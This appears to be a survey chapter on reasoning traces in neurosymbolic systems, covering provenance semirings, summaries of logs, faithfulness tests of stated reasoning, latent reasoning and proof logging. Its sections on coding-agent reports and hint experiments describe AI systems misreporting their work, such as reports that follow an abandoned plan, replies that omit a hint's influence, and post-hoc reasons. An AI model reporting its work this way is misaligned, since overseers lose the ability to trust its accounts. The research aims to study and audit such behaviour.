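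We can calculate such a polynomial once and use it for several purposes. If the tags stand for numbers of copies, with r = 5 and s = 1, the first answer occurs 2 × 25 + 5 × 1 = 55 times. If we replace the tags with "true" or "false", addition with "or", and multiplication with "and", the polynomial shows whether the answer holds.

Circular rules make the polynomial infinite. With the rules "every human is a person" (tag h) and "every person is a human" (tag p), the evaluator can prove that Socrates is a person directly from rule 12, or after any number of detours through "human":

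r₁₂ + r₁₂ · h · p + r₁₂ · (h · p)² + …

*Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) avoids this in a standard way, by using absorptive semirings. In these, a + a · b = a, so a derivation that only adds premises to a simpler one contributes nothing, and the sum above reduces to r₁₂. This works for finding whether the fact holds or how strong its best derivation is, but not for counting derivations.

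Bembenek's definition has only one operation for merging intuition, which it applies to successive steps. A text log can record that two derivations are alternatives, but the definition does not require this, and the model has to keep track of the relationship by reading the log. A runtime could also keep a polynomial for each fact alongside the text, which would at least preserve the structure of the fact's derivations exactly.

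### When the facts are uncertain

A neural network often attaches a probability to a fact, and the tags can carry these too. Suppose a conclusion follows from two facts with strengths 0.9 and 0.8 used together, or from a single alternative fact with strength 0.6. The strength of the conclusion depends on the two operations:

| Joint use | Alternatives | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Maximum | max(0.72, 0.6) = 0.72 |
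| Product | Independent events | 1 − (1 − 0.72)(1 − 0.6) = 0.888 |
| Minimum | Maximum | max(0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 |
| Product | Sum, limited to 1 | 1.32, reduced to 1 |

If the numbers are probabilities of independent facts, 0.888 is the correct result. But we can't apply the independence formula at every step, because derivations may share premises. Suppose a conclusion follows from A and B, and also from A and C, where the three facts are independent and each has probability 0.5. The conclusion holds when A is true and at least one of B and C is, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Each derivation alone has probability 0.25, and treating them as independent gives 0.4375. The formula breaks the distributive law because it treats each derivation as if it had its own copy of A.

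*Scallop* (2023) describes a programming language that lets the programmer choose among such calculations. It extends Datalog, a logic language for databases, with facts whose probabilities come from neural networks. Its built-in options include minimum with maximum, and product with a limited sum. Another option, top-k proofs, stores the k most probable derivations of each fact as a logical formula, and calculates the probability only at the end. This correctly handles premises shared by the derivations it keeps. In the example with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it gives 0.72 when k is 1 and 0.888 when k is 2 or more.

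The final calculation can be very slow when a formula contains many derivations, so Scallop limits their number to k. The default is k = 1, and the paper recommends 3 as usually a good choice. A small k can affect learning as well as the answer, because Scallop trains the network by calculating how much the result would change if each input probability changed. With k = 1, the fact with strength 0.6 does not affect the result, so the network gets no training signal from it. With k = 2, raising 0.6 by 0.01 raises the result by 0.0028.

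Tags can also keep a search going long enough to find a better derivation. In one example, a network estimates the probability of an enemy in each square of a small maze, and the rules look for a safe path between two squares. Scallop sets a path's strength to the minimum tag along it and keeps the maximum over alternative paths. The first path it finds has a strength of 0.1, because it probably runs into an enemy. Longer paths raise the maximum to 0.2 in the fourth round and 0.9 in the sixth. Ordinary Datalog would stop after four rounds, when it had no new facts to add, and would miss the safe path.

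Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compared Scallop with DeepProbLog, which searches exhaustively. On simple questions about images, Scallop took 23 milliseconds per test example and DeepProbLog took 364. The gap was much smaller for adding handwritten digits, at 2.4 milliseconds against 3.2. Scallop's implementation is also efficient in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of keeping only a few derivations.

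Scallop's numbers measure how well the evidence supports a conclusion, while Bembenek's intuition is meant to guide the choice of the next step. A text log also contains things a number cannot, such as why a branch failed. But unlike the text log, the semiring has clear laws for recording which facts support a conclusion.

### Summaries from the log and from the derivation

Bembenek's informal summary would come from the log, but the system could also write one from the derivation alone. Suppose the Socrates evaluator tries the penguin branch before it finds a proof. The derivation contains only rules 1, 6 and 12, while the log also contains the failed attempt and any reasons the model gave for its choices. The two sources are prone to different mistakes:

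| Content | Summary from the derivation | Summary from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branches | Leaves them out | Can describe them, but may present one as part of the proof |
| Assumptions | Can list every premise the proof used | May miss a premise that no entry mentions, or include one the proof never used |
| Steps that did not matter | Leaves out failed steps, but may include many trivial ones | May give failed or trivial steps as much space as important ones |
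| Reasons for choices | Leaves them out | Can repeat them, whether or not they are right |

The derivation is the better source for a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem holds, while the log is better for a developer who wants to know why the search took three hours.

If a language model writes the summary, it may invent a step whichever source it uses. Bembenek's guarantees apply only to the symbolic result, not to a summary written afterwards, so a system can return a correct proof with a wrong explanation. Some parts of the summary do not need a model. For example, the product r₁ · r₆ · r₁₂ lists every premise of that derivation, so an ordinary program can print them.

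### How accurately language models describe proofs

Nobody has measured summaries from a neurosymbolic transition system, so the evidence comes from related tasks. *AIProver* (2026) gives a reason to expect formal proofs to be fairly easy to put into words: they contain every assumption and name every fact they use. Translating in the other direction is harder because ordinary mathematical prose leaves assumptions unstated. *AIProver* reports that models' usual mistakes when describing formal proofs are omissions and wording that drifts from the original meaning. A judge can catch these by comparing the description with the proof, although the judge in that work is itself a language model.

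Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, measured how often such mistakes occur. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, to describe 1,242 steps from 38 Lean proofs in undergraduate calculus. In the full method, a program selects a sentence template for each step and the model fills in the blanks. The model also receives plain-language descriptions of the theorems that the step uses. One of the researchers judged every description:

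| Result | With templates and theorem descriptions | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.1% | 53.2% |
| False statement | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Too little information | 1.5% | 18.4% |
| Unnecessary material | 3.9% | 24.5% |
| Formal code left in the text | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Without templates, the model made slightly fewer false statements, mainly because it left out specific details that the templates required and that it could have got wrong. The proofs averaged 33 steps, so at an error rate of 5.2% per step, more than four in five proofs would contain at least one false description if the errors were independent.

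Hattrori and colleagues then had the model merge the descriptions into a readable proof, following the structure of the Lean proof. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, the Lean proof first establishes an intermediate equation through three rewriting steps. The method summarises those three steps together, then merges the result with the rest of the proof. The researchers compared this method with giving the model all the steps at once, using 17 proofs and a list of key points each summary should contain.

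The structured summaries captured 85.7% of the key points and the unstructured ones 83.3%, a negligible difference. But four of the 17 unstructured summaries contained reasoning that was not in the proof or had serious logical inconsistencies, while Hattrori and colleagues found no such problems in the structured ones. The sample is small, but the results suggest that grouping affects real summaries and that the structure of the derivation, which a plain chronological log does not contain, is a good guide to grouping.

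A rule-based program could write the whole summary without a language model. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) introduces Informath, a system that aims to translate formal proofs from several proof assistants into prose by explicit rules. Critics say such programs produce rigid, unnatural prose, a problem Informath tries to overcome. Even rigid prose may be acceptable in a summary if it contains no invented steps. A language model could then improve the wording, but it might introduce errors.

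### The effect of irrelevant material

The log of a long search contains much that is irrelevant to the final proof. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) tested how irrelevant material affects explanations, using ontologies, which are large collections of formal definitions such as "every graduate is a student". A model received a conclusion and a set of axioms, and had to select the relevant axioms, simplify them and explain step by step how the conclusion followed. A derivation counted as fully correct only if every step was valid and it reached the conclusion.

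Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini conclusions from the medical terminology Snomed CT and increased the number of irrelevant axioms, choosing ones close in meaning to the question:

| Irrelevant axioms for each relevant one | Answers in the required format | Fully correct derivations among those answers | Fully correct derivations among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 80.3% | 74% |
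| 5 | 80.6% | 73.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 64.3% | 50% |
| 20 | 61.7% | 56.0% | 35% |

The 5,000-token limit on answers may have caused some of the formatting failures. Among correctly formatted answers, the share of valid steps fell only from 92.3% to 88.6%, but a few invalid steps were enough to invalidate many derivations.

This task is harder than summarising a finished run, because the model has to find the derivation itself. The two tasks are more similar when the summarising model has to reconstruct the argument from a log full of failed attempts. If the system already has the derivation, it should give the model the derivation and add selected failures only if the reader wants to know about them. Current models are stronger than o4-mini and can probably handle more irrelevant material, but they also produce much longer logs.

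The same model was good at detecting missing premises. When Yang and colleagues removed one to four necessary axioms and asked whether the rest were sufficient, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.93. A model explaining a proof from an incomplete log might therefore often detect the gap if asked to look for one.

### Reports on long runs by coding agents

Coding agents provide evidence about much longer records. They have no paired state and usually no formal derivation, but they write a report when they finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions of developers using these agents for real work. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, an average of 61 per session. Their reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the action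 log.

Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because a summary should not list all 61 calls. The effect of changes of plan is more worrying. The reports did not generally resemble the agent's stated plan more than its actions, but they tended more towards the plan the further the actions departed from it. Readers are therefore most likely to get an account of the plan when the agent did something else, and the log adds the most information in those sessions.

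*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests what a reader can do with a report, in order to separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. At successive points in the run, the study compares answers to the same questions about the state of the task, drawn first from the report and then from the execution record. It also restores missing facts to the report and compares the resulting instructions with those based on the original. The same test would suit a summary of a paired run. If restoring an abandoned branch or an assumption changes what the reader does next, the summary should have included it.

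*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reports may also misdescribe what the agent observed, what its files contain or why a solution works, even when the solution is correct, so passing the final test does not show that the report is accurate. The paper cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie status reports to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made to files, and checks of the resulting state. In a paired system, this would mean linking each sentence of the summary to the rule application or log entry that supports it, and marking any sentence without a link.

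## Whether the reasoning trace explains what the system did

Linking each sentence of a summary to a log entry shows where the sentence came from, but the log entry may be a poor explanation. A reader may want to know which steps the system took, why it took those steps rather than others, and what its symbols stand for. The evaluator produces the derivation by applying the rules, so the derivation records the steps.

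The derivation does not explain why a rule was chosen or what the symbols mean. In the Socrates example, it would be the same if a random number generator, rather than a language model, had picked rule 1, or if "Socrates" referred to a dog and rule 12 were a mistake. An explanation of the choices has to come from the text the model adds to the log, and evidence about what the symbols mean has to come from outside the trace.

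### A reason that follows the choice

In the log of Bembenek's operator solver, the first choice appears as "Guesser chose '+' because it is a common operator". The model was prompted to give an answer in one pair of tags and then a reason in another. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend only on earlier ones. The "+" came before the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced it.

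The logged reason may still be right, since the model could have picked addition because it is common. But the model could also have picked it for another reason, such as its coming first in the list of options. The prompt prints that list from a Python set, whose order can change between runs. When the program falls back on a random pick, the log line still has a slot for a reason, and the example code does not specify what goes there, so the log could contain a reason for a choice that no model made.

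*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also prompts for the answer before the explanation, and labels the result "post-hoc". If the prompt asked for the reason first, the reason could influence the choice, but a model may still settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that prompting a model to explain a decision may also affect the decision.

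Once the reason for a choice is in the log, it becomes part of the input to every later choice. A model given the reason "because it is a common operator" may be more likely to choose the most common remaining operator next time. The reason can therefore affect later choices even if it had no effect on the choice it describes.

### Changing one line and running again

A developer can test how much a log line affects a choice by saving the log just before the choice, deleting or altering the line, and rerunning the choice. In the operator example, the obvious line to test is the one recording that 2 + 4 is not 8, since the model guessed multiplication next.

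If we delete that line, the model will probably still pick multiplication, because the line before it records the counterexample the checker chose, (2, 4, 8). Even if we delete both lines, the model may pick multiplication because it is the most common operator left. In either case, we might wrongly conclude from the unchanged choice that the model had ignored the counterexample.

A better test is to replace (2, 4, 8) with (8, 2, 4) in both lines. Addition still fails on this point, but division is now the only operator that fits. If the model switches to division, it must be using the numbers in the log. A switch to the predicted operator is stronger evidence than the model merely abandoning its original choice.

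*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes a related distinction between two ways of testing a model's written reasoning. Removing steps tests whether the model needs them, while inserting errors tests whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A log line can be unnecessary and still constrain what follows, as might be true of the counterexample here.

The test also needs controls. Identical inputs can give different outputs, so each version of the log needs many runs. A deletion may change the model's behaviour just by breaking the format. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that, because of this, raw counts of changed decisions substantially overestimated how much a model depended on its reasoning. The paper then compared the partial reasoning with neutral filler and found a modest but statistically reliable effect.

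Editing the log cannot show whether "it is a common operator" explains the first choice, because that line did not exist when the model chose. To test that, we have to change the possible causes. We could print "+" in each of the four positions and see whether the choice follows the position, or add to the task description that addition is rare in this kind of data. If the model keeps picking whatever comes first and the remark about addition makes no difference, the stated reason is wrong.

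How far can we trust a test that edits text? Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared it with a change made inside the network. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and stated each intermediate result. Suppose the facts are that Dax's friend is Wug and Wug's friend is Fep, and the model has to find the friend of Dax's friend. It writes "Wug" and then answers "Fep". The experiment worked as follows:

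1. Change a fact so that Dax's friend is Zib, run the model on this version, and save its activations where it writes "Zib".
2. Return to the original problem and substitute those activations where the model writes "Wug", leaving the visible text unchanged.
3. Check whether the final answer becomes Zib's friend instead of Fep.

Substituting activations for the stated step in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases. Replacing the word in the text and letting the model continue changed it in 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated step, by 11.4 percentage points on matched items. Part of that gap may instead come from failed substitutions, because substituting activations for the underlying fact itself, which should always change the answer, changed it in only 83% of cases.

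The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended much less on its stated steps as the chains got longer. For this model, the predicted change occurred in 68.4% of cases with two steps and 29.7% with six, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are tiny by current standards, and looking up made-up facts is simpler than most reasoning.

Testing a reasoning trace by editing its text works better in a paired system than in one long chain of thought. If each choice is a separate call to the model and the log is the model's only record of earlier steps, the test directly measures how changing a log line affects a choice. It does not show how the model got from the log to the choice.

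### Experiments on stated reasons

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define a faithful explanation by four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a stated step would affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the stated reasoning, and not from something else that the reasoning merely justifies.
- Completeness: the explanation includes every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
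- Soundness: the steps follow correct standards of reasoning.

The last condition fits awkwardly, because a model's trace could accurately describe bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say the condition is not strictly required, although they also call the four conditions jointly necessary.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was right and that method works, but the model's explanation left out part of what it did.

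Most of the large experiments test completeness with hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

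*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than parameter count did.

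The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of sycophancy hints, which suggest that the user favours some answer, and 35.5% of consistency hints. The rate depends on how the researcher classifies the replies, too. Young applied three methods to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

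The most relevant result for a paired system is that a keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6% of their final replies. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the reply. A simpler possibility is that replies are short and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, Bembenek's solver logs only the reason given in the reply, where the hint was left out more often in this test. A runtime that can access the thinking should store that as well.

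Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. A counterexample in a log is a helpful hint, so a model might use it and give some other reason for its choice.

These experiments look for omissions in cases chosen to provoke them, and Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measures whether explanations help predict a model's behavior. One model explains its decision, and a second predicts what the first would do if the question were slightly different. With the best explanations, the second model corrected about a third of the predictions it had got wrong without them. But some explanations were highly misleading. In a traffic dilemma, one model's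 explanation implied that it would not swerve, but it did when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

The two kinds of result are compatible because a stated reason can improve our guess about what a model will do next and still omit the cause of a particular choice. A developer can learn something from the log about roughly how a solver picks its operators, but needs to rerun a bad choice to establish why the solver made it.

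Many researchers rely on stated reasoning without testing whether it explains what the system did. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% had a central claim that depended on the reasoning being faithful.

### Networks that imitate a search

A model's explanation is easier to check if it follows a formal language. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used this to test whether networks need meaningful reasoning at all. The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before giving each path, the network had to write a record of the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm.

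A* gives each square n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. The algorithm always expands the open square with the lowest score. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), moving to the free square (1, 4) gives g = 1 and h = 1 + 1 = 2. The record for this step is "create 1 4 c1 c2". A program can check every such line, for example by testing whether the square is a wall or whether the search has already closed it.

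On mazes without loops, a network trained only on solutions found a correct path in 10.0% of cases. Training on correct A* records as well raised this to 79.9%. These mazes were like those in training, and when the path was correct, the network's own record was valid 97.7% of the time. In another experiment, with less training data and mazes harder than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths had a valid record.

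Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with the record from a different maze, so the records still looked like A* but didn't match the problem. The network trained on them never produced a valid record, yet it found the right path in 83.3% of cases, slightly more than the network trained on correct records. On mazes that could contain loops, training on mismatched records raised the score from 56.2% to 89.1%.

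Mixing correct and irrelevant records worked worse than using either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the records help because they are consistent, regardless of what they mean. The finding comes from small networks trained from scratch on one task, although the group reports largely similar results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter language model.

Rewarding correct answers did not restore the link between the reasoning trace and the answer. For the network trained on correct traces, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes that could contain loops, but the share of those correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

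A neurosymbolic transition system cannot return an invalid derivation in this way, but nothing checks the reasons in its log. Bembenek suggests that future work could integrate a network with its intuition during training as well as use. If that training rewarded only good choices, the intuition could become as meaningless as the irrelevant A* records and still improve the choices.

One possible remedy is to reward the explanation too. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes parts of the input to find which factors influence a decision, then rewards explanations that mention those factors and no others. The same method could work for a log, because a developer can change each entry and rerun the choice.

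### Right answers from misread symbols

A network can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol. Many neurosymbolic systems use a neural network to turn an image into symbols and rules to turn the symbols into an answer. The training data often contain only the final answers, because labelling every symbol is expensive. The network may then learn symbols that give the right answers but do not mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

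In their smallest example, a network reads two images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and a rule adds the results. The training set has only two items. The first shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the second shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. These two readings of the images both fit:

| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

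With the shortcut, the rule calculates 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Both answers are right, the addition is correct, and the derivation shows every step. But if the system has to add a 4 and a 2, it calculates 3 + 4 and returns 7 instead of 6.

The shortcut in the table is one of many. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the training data, and only one is intended. More data can rule out the others. If we add two images of a 2 with the label 4, the network has to read the 2 as 2, and therefore the 3 as 3. If we also add a 4 and a 3 with the label 7, it has to read the 4 as 4, and therefore the 5 as 5, which leaves only the intended reading. But another thousand copies of the original two items would not rule out any of the 60 readings.

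Rules that treat two symbols alike cause the same problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop correctly every time, but the explanation "there is a red light" will be false. Suppose we reuse the network in an ambulance that may proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the rules will allow the ambulance to drive on.

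Accuracy on the final answers can't reveal a shortcut, because both readings give the same answers. Marconato and colleagues report that shortcuts are difficult to detect without labels for the symbols themselves, and that how to counter them effectively without expensive labelling is still an open problem. When the rules and training data are small enough, we can count the readings that fit before training, as in the example above. This can show that a shortcut is possible, but not whether a particular network has learned one.

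Another method is to train several networks and compare their symbols. If the networks agree on the answers but disagree on whether an image shows a pedestrian, the training data do not determine what "pedestrian" means. Agreement on the symbols is weaker evidence that the data do determine it, since all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

The risk that a network assigns the wrong symbol to an input differs among the systems that share state. Dhanraj and Eliasmith could measure their encoder's mistakes directly by comparing the digits it read with the true digits. In Chain of Code, a language model has already learned the ordinary meaning of "fruit" from text, so it is unlikely to swap fruits with violins. However, a correct total would not show that it classified every object correctly. In the operator solver, Python defines "+" and "×", so no learned symbol enters the derivation.

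### Opaque premises and a readable argument

Chen (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, argues that a line of reasoning can be interpretable even if nobody can see how its premises were retrieved. We call a person's argument logical if the conclusion follows from the premises, without asking how the brain retrieved those premises from memory.

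Chen compares an integrative approach with a hybrid one. The integrative approach puts the logic inside the neural network, as in his example of a network where every neuron becomes a logic gate such as "and" or "or". The hybrid approach keeps a language model and a symbolic solver separate. In his version, one model writes premises in English, another translates them into a logic program, and a solver called Clingo derives the answer. If the question were whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock, the system might supply the premises that Leonardo died in 1519, that Pollock was born in 1912, and that nobody can train a person born after their death. The solver would then derive the answer "no" from those premises.

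Chen finds the hybrid approach more promising, partly because its reasoning stays readable. Even his small network for predicting breast cancer outcomes has 640 gates, and although we can identify each one, no person can follow an argument that long. This is a reasonable objection to the integrative approach, but it also applies to long derivations. A symbolic solver's million-step proof records exactly what the solver did, but a reader will need a summary.

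Chen's argument about premises is correct but limited. To check whether the conclusion follows, a reader needs only the premises and the derivation. The reader can also check the dates for Leonardo and Pollock without knowing which neurons produced them. Hardly any human argument would count as interpretable if we first had to explain where every premise came from.

The analogy doesn't account for how the system chooses among true premises. Suppose a system advises against a drug and gives three real side effects as premises. The argument may be valid and every premise true, but a reader would judge it differently after learning that the model had omitted a large trial showing a benefit. Search has the same problem, because the final proof omits the branches that the system abandoned.

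The solver's derivation leaves out the translation from English into logic. The solver receives only a name such as `trained_by`, and its derivation looks the same whether or not that name matches the English sentence. In Chen's experiment, the hybrid answered 54.5% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the small language model it used scored 60.6% by reasoning in ordinary text. Only 1.5% of the hybrid's runs failed to produce an answer, and Chen attributes most of the gap to logic programs that ran but misrepresented the sentences. For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver cannot compare.

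The models in that experiment are old, and current ones would translate far better, so the scores are a poor guide to today's accuracy. The mistakes are still a good example of derivations that a reader can follow perfectly even though the symbols are wrong.

This gap is common in the wider literature. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. About 45% of the studies are hybrids. They found that hybrids report traceable reasoning, but evaluation methods vary widely and few studies test explanations on people. They list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

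### When the intuition is not text

If a network's internal state replaced the text log, as Bembenek suggests, the symbolic result would still be sound. But people could no longer read the log, and a developer would have to alter a list of numbers to test an entry.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent evidence on whether such a state can be readable. Its October 2026 system, HybridAgent, is a language model that writes some of its reasoning as text and does the rest in latent steps, which pass vectors forward without turning them into words. It returns to text to call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, or to give an answer. No symbolic evaluator governs its steps, so it is not a neurosymbolic transition system.

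At each latent step, a small added network turns the model's last hidden state h into the next input e:

e = h + W₂ σ(W₁h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Zou and colleagues read a latent step by finding the token whose input vector points in the most similar direction. This turns a sequence of latent steps into rough text that an observer can inspect.

They tested whether the model uses these steps by changing them during runs on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the accuracy of the two larger versions, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters:

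| Change to the latent steps | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replace each vector with that of the nearest token | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Shuffle the vectors within each block | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Add random noise twice the size of the vector | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Use the vectors from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Prevent latent steps, so that all reasoning is text | 80.4% | 78.8% |

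Vectors from another problem hurt performance much more than strong random noise did, so the model evidently uses the content of its latent vectors. But preventing latent steps altogether lowered performance by only 4 to 9 percentage points, so the model can mostly do without them.

The most informative change replaces each vector with that of its nearest token. This removes everything an observer cannot read, yet accuracy fell by only one or two points, so the readable version contains nearly all the information the model needs on these problems. One likely reason is that Zou and colleagues trained the latent vectors to resemble the vectors of the words they replaced. A network free to use its internal state in any way might be much harder to read.

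In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied two earlier latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI. Other researchers had found patterns in these models' hidden states that looked like a search or like steps of arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues found the same patterns in control models that lacked the features supposed to produce them, and the patterns did not consistently affect behaviour. They conclude that readable patterns alone are not enough to establish how such a model reasons, and that this requires matched controls and causal tests.

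Zou and colleagues' changes are causal tests, but they measure only whether accuracy falls. A stricter test, following Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, would replace a latent step that reads as "13" with the vector for "16" and check whether the final answer changes to the one that follows from 16. Until someone does this, the readout is good evidence of what information the vectors carry but weaker evidence of how the model uses it.

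Zou and colleagues also tested how much an observer can learn from the visible text alone. The 14-billion-parameter HybridAgent wrote 284 tokens per problem and took 183 latent steps, while a comparable text-only agent wrote 497 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then judged from the visible text whether each answer was right. It ranked a correct run above an incorrect one with probability 0.86 for HybridAgent and 0.82 for the text-only agent. This does not show that the text gives the real reasons for an answer, because a judge can detect a wrong answer without knowing them.

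To train HybridAgent, Zou and colleagues save every latent vector along with the text and tool results, and replay them exactly. A runtime with neural intuition would need a similar record, because a developer can't change one step and rerun a choice without the state that led to it.

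## Whether the reasoning trace can be audited

An audit is a check by someone who trusts neither the model nor the operator (the person or organisation running the system), such as a regulator or the other side in a lawsuit. The auditor has to establish from a result and a record whether the result follows from approved rules and true premises. Unlike a developer who edits a log and reruns a choice, the auditor cannot assume that the record is genuine.

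### What the record has to contain

| Item in the record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The rules and their version | Whether each step used a rule that applied on the day of the run |
| The starting state | Whether the system worked on the question the user asked |
| Evidence for each premise | Whether the premise matches its source |
| Every transition | Whether each state follows from the one before |
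| The model's version, settings, inputs and outputs | What the model had to go on, and whether a rerun gives the same output |

An auditor needs the version of the rules that was used in the run. If the operator corrects a rule on Tuesday, an auditor who has only the new rules may reject a derivation that was legal on Monday. The operator could also rewrite the record after a complaint. One defence is to give a third party a cryptographic hash of the record at the end of each run. The hash is a short number computed from the record, and it changes if anyone alters the record. It can therefore expose later tampering, but it cannot show that the record was true when the operator saved it.

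The auditor can check the transitions without the model. To check the proof that Socrates is mortal, a replay program starts with that goal and reads "rule 1, rule 6, rule 12" from the record. It applies the three rules in order, without searching, and confirms that no goals are left. If a rule did not fit the current goal, the replay would fail. The system's reason for trying rule 1 first does not affect the check, because any sequence of allowed choices that leaves no goals is a proof.

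Replay cannot check the model's reasons in the same way. Rerunning the same model version with the same input and settings may reproduce the sentence "because it is a common operator", but this shows only that the model repeats the words, not that the reason explains the choice.

A negative answer needs a longer record than a positive one because the argument for it consists entirely of failed branches, which a positive proof can leave out. Suppose the system reports that it cannot prove that Socrates is a bird. To check this, the auditor has to see that only rules 9, 10 and 11 conclude that something is a bird, and that no rule proves that Socrates is a songbird, a raptor or a penguin.

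### Proof logging in SAT solvers

SAT solvers already produce records that an outsider can check. When a solver finds values that make a formula true, anyone can verify them by substitution. An answer of "unsatisfiable" alone gives the user nothing to check, as Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Users have some reason to doubt that answer. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that leading solvers contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code and are prone to subtle bugs.

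With proof logging, the solver writes down each deduction and a much smaller program checks them. Philipp illustrates this with four clauses that no values of x and y can satisfy together:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate, in a format called LRAT, has two steps:

- Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The assumption fails, so x must be true.
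- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false.

The hints specify which clauses the checker should use and in what order. An older format, DRAT, omits them, so the checker has to search for the right clauses. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the problem, but that LRAT checking is much faster.

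These certificates are a normal requirement in the field. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to write one for each unsatisfiable problem. A solver has 5,000 seconds to find an answer, and the checking tools have 45,000 seconds to confirm it. If the checking tools run out of time, the problem counts as unsolved. Certificates also work when many machines solve one problem together. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified real-time checker for such runs, with less than 20% overhead compared with unverified checking.

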